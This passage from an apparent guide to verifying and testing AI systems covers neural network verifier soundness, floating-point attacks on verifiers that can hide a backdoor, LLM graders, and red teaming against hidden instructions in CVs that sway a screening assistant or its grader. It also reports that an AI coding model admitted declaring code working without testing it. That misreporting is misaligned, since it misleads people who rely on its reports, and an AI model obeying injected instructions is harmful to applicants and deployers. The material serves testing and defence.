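The first network's 17.5-point gap consists of images that it classifies correctly but for which the verifier found a harmful change or ran out of time. The wider network looks less robust, but the time limit could be the reason. If every timeout had ended in a proof, the wider network's figure would have been 74.6%, against 72.6% for the first network.

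Training a network to be robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Networks trained without regard to proofs classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. When Kaulen trained the standard network to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, its accuracy on the original images fell to 57.2%, and the verifier could prove robustness for only 35.5% of them. A provider considering this training has to decide whether users are better off with a system that withstands small disturbances but makes more mistakes on normal inputs. For the bank, where most errors come from ordinary applications, such a system could easily be the worse choice.

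These percentages summarize proofs that each cover a small box around one test image. A new photograph is not guaranteed to fall inside any of these boxes.

### Attempts on language models

The company that owns the screening assistant's language model has the weights a verifier needs, but nobody is close to verifying an entire modern language model.

The number of possible texts is one obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of twenty tokens. A verifier that could only query the model might have to try them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) concludes that proofs are practical only where a compact description, such as a set of rules, defines the permitted inputs.

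Another obstacle is the architecture of language models. They are transformers, which compute how strongly one word influences another by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input. The linear bounds that work for ReLU don't fit such products well. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) tightened the bounds in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, for example, their product is at most q and also at most k. An earlier method always used the same one of these bounds. The smaller of the two is tighter, and it equals q − ReLU(q − k), so a verifier can apply the tuning methods it already has for ReLU.

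Liu and colleagues tried this on ten transformers, with one to six layers, that judge whether a review is positive or negative. The inputs varied in the numbers that represent a single word. The new method proved robustness for variations up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method could handle, but it was much slower. On one set of reviews, the six-layer model took an average of 16 minutes per task instead of 11 seconds. These models classify text but do not generate it, and Liu and colleagues describe transformer verification as still at "a very early stage".

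*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports experiments on a larger model, GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The paper aims to prove that findings about parts of a model, such as which word a component attends to most, also hold for inputs close to the one studied. Such proofs may help researchers understand a model, but they don't establish that its answers are safe.

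For now, it is more practical to verify a small network that works alongside the large one. In the SafeNLP benchmark, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. One of the benchmark's tasks is to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers generated variations of each sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all their lists. The property to verify is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly, and only 418 of the 1,080 properties were true.

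The designers suggest using such networks as filters in front of larger systems. For example, the assistant's provider could train a small filter to catch CVs with hidden instructions and then verify it. The proof would cover only the filter, and it would not apply if a new wording produced numbers outside the box. A counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

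### What a proof leaves open

Suppose the verifier proves the bank's income rule for all incomes from €0 to €500,000. The proof doesn't cover an applicant who earns €600,000. It also doesn't cover applicants with no recorded income if the bank's software enters −1 for a missing value, because −1 is outside that range. The bank can handle both cases by having the software send every application outside the range to a member of staff.

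The property may also fail to capture what people care about. A network that gives every applicant the same score satisfies the income rule and is perfectly robust. Proofs therefore have to accompany accuracy tests rather than replace them.

Fairness proofs are especially easy to misread. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) describes a verifier that can prove, for networks used in credit approval, that changing a sensitive attribute such as sex doesn't change the decision for any input in a region. If the bank's network doesn't take sex as an input, this is true automatically. The network could still turn down far more women than men because of other inputs, such as career breaks. A verifier also can't prove from the network alone that the gap in approval rates stays within the bank's 10-point limit, because the gap depends on who applies.

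The proof applies to one set of weights. Compressing the network to make it faster changes the weights slightly, so the proof may no longer hold. Tumlin and colleagues' tool can treat the weights as uncertain. In a test on a network that reads handwritten digits, they allowed changes in one layer about as large as the rounding in 8-bit compression. The tool proved that the classification stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an older method. The tool doesn't yet model the arithmetic that compressed networks use when they run.

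The tool can also sample inputs to give a probabilistic guarantee for networks that are too large for exact analysis. This guarantee belongs in the file as a statistical result, not a proof.

The network is only one part of the system. A proof about the credit scorer does not rule out errors elsewhere, such as a mistyped cut-off or software that reads a monthly income as an annual one.

### Where aviation guidance puts such proofs

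Aviation regulators have thought about learned components for longer than most regulators, because a wrong collision warning can steer a pilot towards the other aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a concept paper by EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. Traditional aviation development follows a V shape, in which each stage of design has a matching stage of testing. EASA's version is a W, which adds stages for training the model, verifying it and gathering evidence that the learning process was sound.

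The concept paper requires an applicant to set numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data, verify the model against a formal specification, and show that it is stable and robust in all its intended conditions, including rare ones. Tests alone can't meet these objectives, so proofs have a role, but formal verification can meet only some of them.

None of this is a finished route to certification yet. Christensen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, call the EASA paper and the corresponding documents from the FAA, the US regulator, initial guidance. They describe AS6983, the standard that an American and European industry group is writing for machine learning in aviation, as forthcoming. Researchers have shown for a few applications, such as reading runway signs, that machine learning can fit existing processes up to the middle of aviation's five assurance levels.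 Above that level, the standard methods are not enough.

Industry is already trying out proofs on realistic components. The aircraft supplier Collins Aerospace gave VNN-COMP three networks that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. Seven tools solved all 62 properties specified for these networks, which include robustness to sensor errors and rules like the bank's, under which a shift in the inputs must move the estimate in the right direction.

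Checking every case is sometimes a better way to get a guarantee than formal proof. Collision-avoidance networks replace tables of advisories that are too big for aircraft computers, so each network must agree with its table. Christensen and colleagues run the network on every entry in a simplified table and store the entries it gets wrong in a small table of exceptions, which the aircraft's software would check first. The best networks got at least 97% of entries right, and the combined system for horizontal manoeuvres was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table. The guarantee covers every entry but doesn't automatically extend to the values between entries. An earlier version of the method used formal verifiers to cover continuous regions for part of the table. The bank can't use either approach, because no table lists the right decision for every possible borrower.

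ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the main reference outside aviation. It sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness. Because it is a methodology, it doesn't specify which properties the bank's network must have or how large the region should be. The bank has to derive both from the risks it identified under Article 9 and justify its choices, for example by explaining why it considered errors of up to 2% and not 5%.

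## Checking whether a verification tool can be trusted

A formal verifier is a program and can have bugs. Most verifiers are sound in theory, but their code doesn't always implement the method correctly. If a bug makes a verifier report a false property as proved, the bank could unknowingly put a worthless proof in its file.

The 2026 verification competition gives some idea of how often tools go wrong. For its main track of 3,373 tasks, Ladner and colleagues counted the answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

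| Tool | Penalised answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 of the 24 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on SafeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on SafeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | Aircraft networks and distorted digits |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| Bright, n2v, NNV, PyRAT, Vibecheck | None listed | |

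These counts mix two kinds of error. A tool may report a proof of a false property, or it may report a violation without a valid counterexample. The second kind is much less dangerous, because anyone can run the network on the supposed counterexample and see that it doesn't violate the property.

Most of Agate's penalties seem to be of the second kind. Its sole developer, David Shriver, blames the early prototype's result partly on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. On the Collins Aerospace networks, other tools found 17 violated properties and Agate received 17 penalties, so it had probably detected the violations but couldn't document them. The published counts don't separate the two kinds for NeuralSAT or nnenum.

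### How the organisers decide who is wrong

For most tasks, nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the organisers require the one that reports a violation to support it with a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, they penalise every tool that reported a proof; otherwise, they penalise the tool that reported the violation. Kaulen and colleagues applied the same rule in 2025.

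In the competition, a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. Otherwise, the false proof earns as many points as a real one. For example, SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the range of those outputs looks safe. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 of them and penalised it only twice.

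The results on the vision transformer benchmark are harder to interpret. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, finished tenth overall but received credit for proving all 200 properties, while the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123. ACT may have found a much better method for transformers, though it solved only 49 of 200 tasks on the CIFAR-100 image classifiers. The scoring can't confirm its transformer result. The transformer benchmark's designers had removed most properties for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools.

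*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen et al., 2024) reports that a 2023 version of the verifier Marabou also scored 100% on vision transformers in that year's competition. The result later turned out to be unsound.

### Test sets with known answers

One way around the problem is to build tasks with known answers. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this in SAT ReLU. He generated 100 random logic formulas, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a small network, much as in the Reluplex proof about 3-SAT. The answer to each logic problem is therefore also the answer to the corresponding verification task.

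Four tools, including α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Vibecheck, got all 100 right. CORA got 99 right and one wrong. Every network in the test has one hidden layer and uses only ReLU, so a tool could pass and still handle other kinds of layer incorrectly.

SoundnessBench covers more kinds of network. Most verifiers first run a quick attack and start the proof only if the attack finds nothing. To test the proof code, Zhou and colleagues therefore needed counterexamples that attacks would miss. They trained networks to misclassify certain chosen points but withstand attacks everywhere else nearby. They then ran a much stronger attack, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every planted counterexample it found. This left 206 false properties across 26 networks. They mixed these properties with 260 ordinary properties so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

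The test exposed errors in three established tools. On two networks with average-pooling layers, which shrink an image by averaging neighbouring values, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported every false property as proven when they split on neurons. The bug was in auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to calculate bounds. Its code was written for averaging windows that don't overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 of 30 false properties as proven on three other networks. Its developers suspected a problem in how it worked with Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

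Passing SoundnessBench is weaker evidence that a verifier is sound than these discoveries suggest. Zhou and colleagues also sabotaged two verifiers, for example by making them skip some of the cases into which they had divided a problem. On the four networks tested, the benchmark caught no false proofs until the verifiers skipped at least 38% of new cases in each round.

SoundnessBench also comes from an interested party. The team behind α,β-CROWN proposed the competition's version, and members of that team co-wrote the original paper. In the team's favour, the benchmark exposed a bug in the team's own software, and α,β-CROWN's only penalty in 2026 came on this benchmark. But the team knows more about the test than its rivals do. In the competition's 60 tasks, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. As a tool gets better at finding the planted counterexamples, the benchmark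 tests its proof code less.

The bank could do the same with its own network by training a copy of the credit scorer to break the income rule for one secret, unusual applicant, checking that ordinary attacks don't find that applicant, and then running the verifier on the copy. If the verifier reports a proof that the copy follows the rule, the bank shouldn't rely on the verifier for the real network.

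### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Even a verifier without bugs usually reasons about an idealised network. Proofs generally assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. A common 32-bit format stores about seven significant digits, and above 16,777,216 it can represent only even whole numbers. Suppose part of a network calculates

(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

A network might add a very large number to x and then subtract the same number. In exact arithmetic the result is x, so a verifier can correctly prove that it is at least 0.9 whenever x is between 0.9 and 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, x is lost to rounding in the addition and the result is 0. If the computer does the subtraction first, the result is x again, so two programs can run the same network and get different results.

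Attackers can exploit this gap. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori et al., 2021) describes small networks that use very large and very small numbers to mislead a verifier, and shows that someone could hide such a network inside a larger one as a backdoor. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) presents inputs to ordinary trained networks that broke robustness claims made by a complete verifier. The first attack mainly concerns providers that buy models from suppliers they don't trust. The second needs no tampering with the network, but it works only very close to the point where a decision changes.

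The competition ran into the same difficulty with counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that broke the task's limits by a small fixed tolerance. This could turn a true property into a false one, so that two contradictory answers both counted as correct. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the limits. The organisers run it through the network in one fixed software environment and look at the output:

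- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and tools that reported a proof lose points.
- If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against anyone else.

Two tools can give contradictory answers and both earn points, and this seems to have happened. In a set of 50 tasks about cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 properties as proved and the other 16 as violated, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations. At least one property was therefore reported as both proved and violated, but no tool received a penalty. Rounding is the most likely explanation.

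One remedy is to include rounding in the verification. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. They don't say this of graphics processors, which provide much of the speed on large networks, and PyRAT ran on a machine with a graphics processor in the 2026 competition. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) argues that the software implementing a network must also be proved correct before it is used in safety-critical systems. Tools for verifying ordinary software can in principle do this, because they can model rounding and other low-level details of the code.

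An easier remedy is for the bank to prove a slightly stricter limit than it needs. If it can tolerate a raise lowering an applicant's score by 0.001, it can set the limit in the proof at 0.0009, leaving 0.0001 for rounding errors. This works only if the network's weights are moderate in size, since very large weights can magnify those errors. The bank should also test the finished software on inputs where the proof only narrowly met the limit.

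### Proofs that a small program can check

A better safeguard against bugs in the verifier is to make it write down its proof, so that a second, much simpler program can check each step. The last section's small network shows how this works:

y = ReLU(2x − 1) + ReLU(1 − 2x)

The claim is that y never exceeds 1.5 for x between 0 and 1. The verifier writes down one split and two multipliers:

1. Split the region where 2x − 1 changes sign.
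2. Where 2x − 1 is at least 0, y equals 2x − 1. Multiply the limit x ≤ 1 by 2, which gives y ≤ 1.
3. Where 2x − 1 is negative, y equals 1 − 2x. Multiply the limit x ≥ 0 by 2, which again gives y ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole region and does the multiplication in exact fractions. It doesn't matter how the verifier found the split or the multipliers. If a bug had made the verifier skip the second case, as in the sabotage experiment, the checker would have detected that part of the region was missing. People have to trust only the checker, which can be short enough to read in full or even prove correct.

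The main drawback of proofs is their size. A proof of a hard property may need a million cases, each with its own multipliers, and the verifier has to record them all. Few tools can produce proofs so far. Marabou's developers added proof production in 2022, and NeuralSAT's developers have published a method for producing and checking proofs, but a checker built for one verifier usually can't check another's results. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.

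A proof can pass the check and still prove the wrong property. Until 2026, the competition's language for properties had no standard parser, so each team wrote its own, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. If a parser misreads "at least" as "at most", the verifier may produce a valid proof of the opposite property. The new version of the language has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers, which should make such errors rarer. A checked proof also doesn't solve the rounding problem unless its calculations cover rounded arithmetic.

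### Running a second verifier

Until more tools produce proofs, the bank can run two verifiers and accept a property only if both prove it. This helps only if the tools are likely to make different mistakes. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have been a bad pair for a network with average pooling, since both relied on the faulty library, which SuperSimple also uses. Several tools also depend on Gurobi.

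PyRAT is a better second tool for checking α,β-CROWN's results because it calculates bounds differently and produced none of the false proofs that SoundnessBench exposed. However, its code is closed, and the free licence covers only academic research. It also can't confirm a proof unless it can solve the same problem. α,β-CROWN won the competition's main track with 1,982 properties proved, while PyRAT proved 1,586, so PyRAT could have confirmed at most 80% of α,β-CROWN's proofs. The bank's network is small, which makes PyRAT more likely to succeed.

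### Tool qualification and who would do the work

Aviation and the car industry already have procedures for deciding how much to trust a tool. Under DO-330, the aviation standard, a company must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The standard has five qualification levels, with the strictest for tools that could put a fault into the aircraft's software, such as code generators. A verifier can only miss faults, not introduce them, so it usually falls under level 5, the least strict. It moves up to level 4 if the software is highly critical and the company uses the verifier's results to justify skipping other checks.

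At level 5, the company using the tool writes down what the tool must do and tests that it does so in the company's own setting. The company needs no records from the tool's developers. From level 4 upwards, the company also needs evidence about the tool's internal requirements and development.

Under ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, the need to qualify a tool depends on whether a malfunction in it could introduce or miss a fault, and on how likely people are to notice the malfunction. If they would very probably notice, the tool needs no qualification. Otherwise, the company can qualify it using its record in use, an assessment of its development process, or tests of the tool itself. For the most critical functions, the standard recommends such tests, or a tool developed to a safety standard, over the other two methods.

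Neither standard applies to a credit scorer, and the AI Act has no equivalent. The reasoning is still relevant, and an open-source verifier could probably meet the lighter demands. Users can read its code, run its tests and look up past bugs, which a closed tool may not allow. But somebody has to write the requirements, run the tests and repeat the work for each new version, and a university team has little reason to do this. The AI Act does not oblige the team to help, researchers build careers on new methods and competition results, and students leave when they graduate.

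The competition record can't fill this gap by itself. α,β-CROWN's developers publish one version for reproducing the competition results and tell everyone to use another for everything else, so the 2026 results are evidence about a version the bank isn't supposed to use.

In aviation, some companies sell qualification kits, which contain the documents and tests that a customer needs for a particular tool. Companies could sell similar kits for an open verifier if enough aircraft or car makers wanted them, but the bank alone is too small a customer. Having several users pay for one qualified proof checker would be more efficient. The checker would seldom change, and both standards set lower requirements for a verifier whose output is checked, so researchers could keep improving their verifiers without restarting the qualification each time.

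### A verifier written by AI

Vibecheck is a test case for how much a tool's origin should matter. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, two researchers at Stony Brook University, built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using the model Claude Opus 4.8. Vibecheck received no penalties and almost matched α,β-CROWN, which has years of published research behind it. An older verifier from the same university, nnenum, whose 2026 team included both Wehbe and Bak, received 58 penalties.

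There are good reasons to be wary of software written with AI agents. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) compares the evidence that different techniques produce. Formal verification produces machine-checkable proofs, while AI agents produce counterexamples and explanations, with the weakness that an agent "makes stuff up". In one of Vojdani's sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote that it had declared some code to be working without testing it.

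Vibecheck's clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a false proof can be detected only where somebody has a counterexample. The tools together found violations of 1,183 properties in the main track, and Vibecheck found 1,161 of these. It missed the violation on the other 22, so those are the only properties where a false proof could have been detected. It reported none, which is encouraging. But by the earlier formula for trials without a failure, 22 successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 13%, and the 22 properties aren't a random sample.

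The same limits apply to hand-written tools. Experts developed auto_LiRPA and published their methods, but it still gave wrong bounds for average pooling until SoundnessBench exposed the bug. The competition also asks every tool for evidence when it reports a violation, but not when it reports a proof.

Under DO-330, Vibecheck could probably qualify at level 5, where tests of the tool are enough. Level 4 would be harder because someone would have to show that the code follows from written requirements. This distinction seems reasonable because, without checkable proofs, the way a tool was developed is one of the few clues to errors that tests have missed. It hardly matters whether a person or a language model wrote the verifier if a trusted checker can check its proofs.

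AI could also make it cheaper to check one verifier's results with another. If two people can build a competitive verifier in two months, a group of banks could afford one of its own. The new tool might not be very independent, though, because the language model used to write it may well have learned from the public code of existing verifiers and could repeat their mistakes. People would probably do more good by working on the checker, which is small enough for them to understand completely.

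## Testing applications built on language models

The screening assistant writes prose, its answers vary between runs, and its provider can't see the weights of the underlying model, so few of the bank's methods work for it without changes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published a voluntary procedure for testing this kind of system. Its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real products. ("LLM" stands for large language model.) The tester identifies the risks and sets thresholds, tests the whole application's output and the components behind it, then analyses the results.

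### Risks and thresholds

IMDA names five common risks. For each, the assistant's provider writes down what a failure would look like and how much of it is acceptable:

| Risk | Example in the screening assistant | Provider's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | A summary mentions a degree that isn't in the CV | Under 5% of summaries |
| Bias in decision making | The recommendation depends on the candidate's sex | Swapping a man's name for a woman's moves the interview rate by under 3 points |
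| Undesirable content | An explanation repeats a stereotype | None in 200 test cases |
| Data leakage | One candidate's summary contains another's address | None in 200 test cases |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Hidden text in a CV changes the recommendation | No known attack works |

Not every risk matters for every application. In IMDA's example of a medical chatbot, leakage and attacks matter less because only hospital staff use it. That reasoning would not hold for the assistant because, although its users are also staff, it reads CVs written by strangers, some of whom have a motive to cheat.

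IMDA rejects a single baseline for all applications, because an error that is harmless in a poetry generator could injure a patient if a medical chatbot made it. Each organisation has to set its own thresholds. Where no law sets a threshold, IMDA suggests comparing the application with the people who did the job before, similar products, the underlying model or an earlier version. The assistant's provider asked recruiters to summarise a batch of CVs, found unsupported claims in 5% of their summaries, and used that rate as its limit for inaccuracy. Human performance would be a worse standard for bias, since recruiters may discriminate too.

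The Starter Kit lets an organisation relax a threshold after testing if it documents a good reason, such as a new downstream safeguard. A provider under the AI Act should be careful here, because Article 9 requires thresholds to be defined before testing. It is safer to treat the relaxed figure as a new threshold and test against it with new cases.

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. These samples are small, and 50 prompts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. IMDA also states, incorrectly, that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is 63%, and 99.99% confidence requires about 92,000 prompts.

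### How a harness runs a test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation shows how a test runs. One CV would pass through the dataset, solver and scorer like this:

1. The dataset supplies an input, here a job description and a CV, and a target, such as a list of the facts that the CV supports.
2. The solver puts the input into a prompt template and may add a system prompt, meaning standing instructions to the model.
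3. The solver sends the result to the model and collects the answer. To test the whole application, the provider replaces this step with a call to the finished assistant, which applies its own instructions and document reader.
4. The scorer compares the answer with the target, either by matching text or by asking another model.
5. The harness averages the scores and writes a log.

Moonshot works similarly but uses different terms. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Components of Moonshot*, a connector links the toolkit to the application, a recipe combines datasets, prompt templates and metrics, and a cookbook groups recipes. Moonshot also converts scores into letter grades, and in one example an application that scores 50% gets a C. The grade cutoffs are a matter of judgment, so the provider should report the percentage. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* offers ready-made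 tests for four of the five risks. It has none for bias in decision making, for which IMDA recommends no public benchmark because fairness depends too much on how the application is used.

An assessor will later want to see the Inspect log. The UK AI Security Institute's *Log Files* lists its contents, including the model, the solvers, the generation settings, and every input, output and score. If someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original and can record who changed it and why. By default, Inspect saves the raw exchange with the model only for the first few calls and for errors, so the provider should switch on full recording before a test that will go into its conformity file.

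A harness also needs rules for answers it can't score. The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* counts an answer from the tested model as wrong if it is in the wrong format, but leaves a grader's unreadable verdict out of the calculation. Suppose a grader reviews 500 summaries, returns no readable verdict on 50, and finds 9 bad ones among the other 450. Inspect would report that 2% are bad. Even if every readable verdict is right, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.8% to 11.8%, and confusing summaries are probably the most likely to get unreadable verdicts. Repeating the test can hide the problem, because if a summary gets one readable verdict and one unreadable one, the default average uses the readable verdict and no longer counts the summary as unscored.

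### Settings that change the score

The same assistant can get different scores on the same CVs, depending on the settings:

| Setting | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Template | If the template demands a fixed closing phrase, sensible answers without the phrase count as wrong |
| Sampling temperature | At higher values, the model picks less likely words more often, so borderline recommendations vary more |
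| Number of repeats | One run may catch a lucky answer, and counting the best of several runs raises the score |
| System prompt | An instruction to be strict can lower the interview rate for everyone, or for some groups more than others |
| Tool access | With web search, the assistant might find a candidate's age or photograph |

Repeated attempts raise the chance that a model succeeds at least once. One of Inspect's example tasks gives a model three attempts to find a piece of text hidden on an isolated computer. If a model succeeds in 40% of single attempts and its attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 78% of tasks. The same calculation applies to attacks on the assistant, where a hidden instruction that works one time in ten will work at least once in 88% of sets of 20 applications. The provider should therefore report the average over repeated runs for ordinary errors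 and the worst run for attacks.

When the provider ran the same 500 CVs twice without changing anything, 15 recommendations flipped. IMDA advises fixing large inconsistencies before measuring bias, for example by lowering the temperature. A lower temperature makes the results easier to repeat, though a borderline candidate may then get the same arbitrary answer every time. Some models don't allow the temperature to be lowered, and Inspect drops the setting when an OpenAI model reasons before answering.

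Other changes are outside the provider's control. For example, a company that rents out a model could compress it without telling its customers, and in Zhang and Chu's experiment, compression changed how many people a model selected. The provider can measure the effect of each setting it does control by varying them one at a time on the same CVs. It should run the final test with the settings its customers will use.

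### When a model does the grading

Checking 1,000 summaries against their CVs takes people weeks, so testers often use a model grader, a language model that scores another system's outputs. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's summaries contain a claim the CV doesn't support, and that the grader catches 90% of these bad summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones.

| | Summaries | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
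| Bad | 20 | 18 |
| Good | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67 |

The reported rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and almost three-quarters of the grader's flags are false alarms. The provider would wrongly conclude that the assistant had exceeded its 5% limit. The grader also understates increases. If the true rate doubled to 4%, the reported rate would rise only to 8.4%.

If t is the share of bad outputs that the grader catches and f the share of good outputs that it flags, a true rate θ produces a reported rate of θt + (1 − θ)f. Solving for θ gives the correction that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) sets out:

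θ = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

For the assistant, this is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, which is the true rate. The same grader would underestimate the rate if more than a third of the summaries were bad, because the bad summaries it missed would outnumber the good ones it wrongly flagged.

The provider has to estimate t and f from human labels. It has people label a set of summaries without seeing the grader's verdicts, settles their disagreements by a fixed rule, and counts how often the grader agrees with the final labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in these estimates. If people label 100 bad and 100 good summaries and find exactly the rates above, the 95% interval for the assistant runs from 0% to about 6.5%, so the provider still can't tell whether the assistant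 meets the 5% limit.

Most of the uncertainty comes from f, because nearly all the summaries are good. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot, followed by more labels of whichever kind narrows the interval most. For the assistant, reading a random sample without the grader would work better still. If people read 1,000 random summaries and find 20 bad ones, the interval runs from 1.2% to 3.1%, which is clearly within the limit. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the grader method would need about three times as many labels to reach the same precision, even with unlimited graded outputs. If the grader flagged only 0.5% of good summaries, the method would need about a third as many labels as the random sample. A provider that wants to save human time should first reduce its grader's false alarms.

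*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when t − f is small. If a grader catches 60% of bad outputs and flags 40% of good ones, an error of 1 point in the reported rate becomes an error of 5 points in the corrected one. The paper also describes an alternative, PPI++, which starts from the human labels and uses the grader to adjust for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose people read 300 random summaries and find 8 bad ones, or 2.7%. The grader flagged 7.7% of those 300 but only 6.7% of the full set, so the sample probably contained a slightly higher share of bad summaries than the full set. PPI++ lowers the estimate by part of that 1-point difference, to about 2.4%.

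Lee and colleagues object that methods like this become biased if the labelled outputs differ in kind from the tested ones. The simple correction still works if t and f stay the same, but the provider can't safely assume that after moving to a new language model. A better model may make fewer but more plausible mistakes, which the old grader would miss more often. The provider should label a new sample each time it changes models.

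The UK AI Security Institute's *Model Grading* explains that Inspect uses the tested model to grade itself unless the tester names another model. This is a poor default for a conformity test, because a model that misread a CV once may well misread it again. The tester can set an option that stops the run if no grader is named. The grader also reads text that candidates wrote, so hidden instructions in a CV could influence the grader's verdict as well as the tested model's recommendation. Inspect puts a random code on the markers around each piece of text and tells the grader to ignore markers without it. Candidates can't know the code in advance, so they can't fake a marker, but the grader may still follow instructions inside the marked text.

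Inspect can also use a panel of graders and take the majority verdict. Three independent graders as good as the one above would catch 97% of bad summaries and flag 0.7% of good ones. But graders have often learned from similar data and make some of the same mistakes, so the provider should calibrate the panel against human labels too.

### Changing one detail of an application

IMDA describes two ways to test for bias. Parity testing compares error rates between groups, as the bank did, and requires the right answer for each person. For job applicants, the provider would have to ask experts which applicants deserved an interview, and the experts may share the bias the test is meant to detect. Perturbation testing avoids this problem because the tester only changes one detail that shouldn't matter and checks whether the decision changes.

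The provider makes two versions of each of 500 CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. It uses many different names, since a single name may also suggest a social class, and changes the email address to match. The recommendation differs between the two versions for 18 of the 500 CVs. When identical CVs are run twice, 15 recommendations change, so the number of differences could be noise. However, the differences are uneven, with the woman's version losing the interview in 14 cases and the man's in 4. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

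To measure the effect more precisely, the provider runs each version ten times. The assistant recommends an interview in 41.0% of runs with men's names and 39.4% with women's, a difference of 1.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.4. The whole interval is below the 3-point limit, so the assistant meets it. The interval also excludes zero, so the names do affect the recommendations, and the limit would be hard to defend to a woman who lost an interview because of her name.

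In one of IMDA's case studies, the testing firm Asenion examined a screening tool by Mind Interview, a Taiwanese start-up. Asenion kept the candidates' interview answers fixed, varied their sex and race, and applied the four-fifths rule to the scores. That rule is much too lenient for this kind of test because it is meant for groups of real applicants, whose qualifications may differ. Here the candidates differ only in sex and race, so a ratio of 0.8 would mean that a fifth of those who would otherwise have succeeded were rejected solely because of their sex or race. The assistant's ratio is 0.96, which would pass easily.

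The provider should also vary indirect clues, such as a career break to look after children. A fair comparison gives both versions of the candidate the same gap, say 18 months, and changes only the reason, for example from childcare to travel. If only one version had a gap, that candidate would also have less experience. IMDA also recommends combining clues, since the assistant may penalise childcare only under a woman's name. Someone also has to read the assistant's explanations, because a candidate may get an interview under either name but with the comment that women are naturally suited to the role.

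### What red teaming adds

All these tests look for failures that somebody anticipated. In red teaming, people or programs probe a system and adapt each new attempt to the system's last answer. This can uncover unexpected weaknesses, including ones that appear only after several exchanges. IMDA recommends choosing the team to suit the question. For example, security specialists know how to hide instructions in a document, and recruiters know which flattering phrases candidates already use.

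Software can do part of this work. An attacking model writes a prompt and revises it until the answer is scored as a successful attack. A model usually does the scoring, so some reported successes are false alarms. These are easier to deal with than errors in an average, because a person can rerun the attack and check the result. When the testing firm Advai examined CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams, it began with public sets of attacks and then had people write 386 custom ones, which were essential for finding weaknesses specific to the service.

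A red team's success rate does not predict the share of candidates who will cheat successfully, because red teamers choose attacks they expect to work and nobody knows how many candidates will try the same ones. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists. If a red team finds nothing, the provider should record how many people tried, for how long and with what expertise, because failing to break the assistant in a single afternoon is weak evidence that it is secure.

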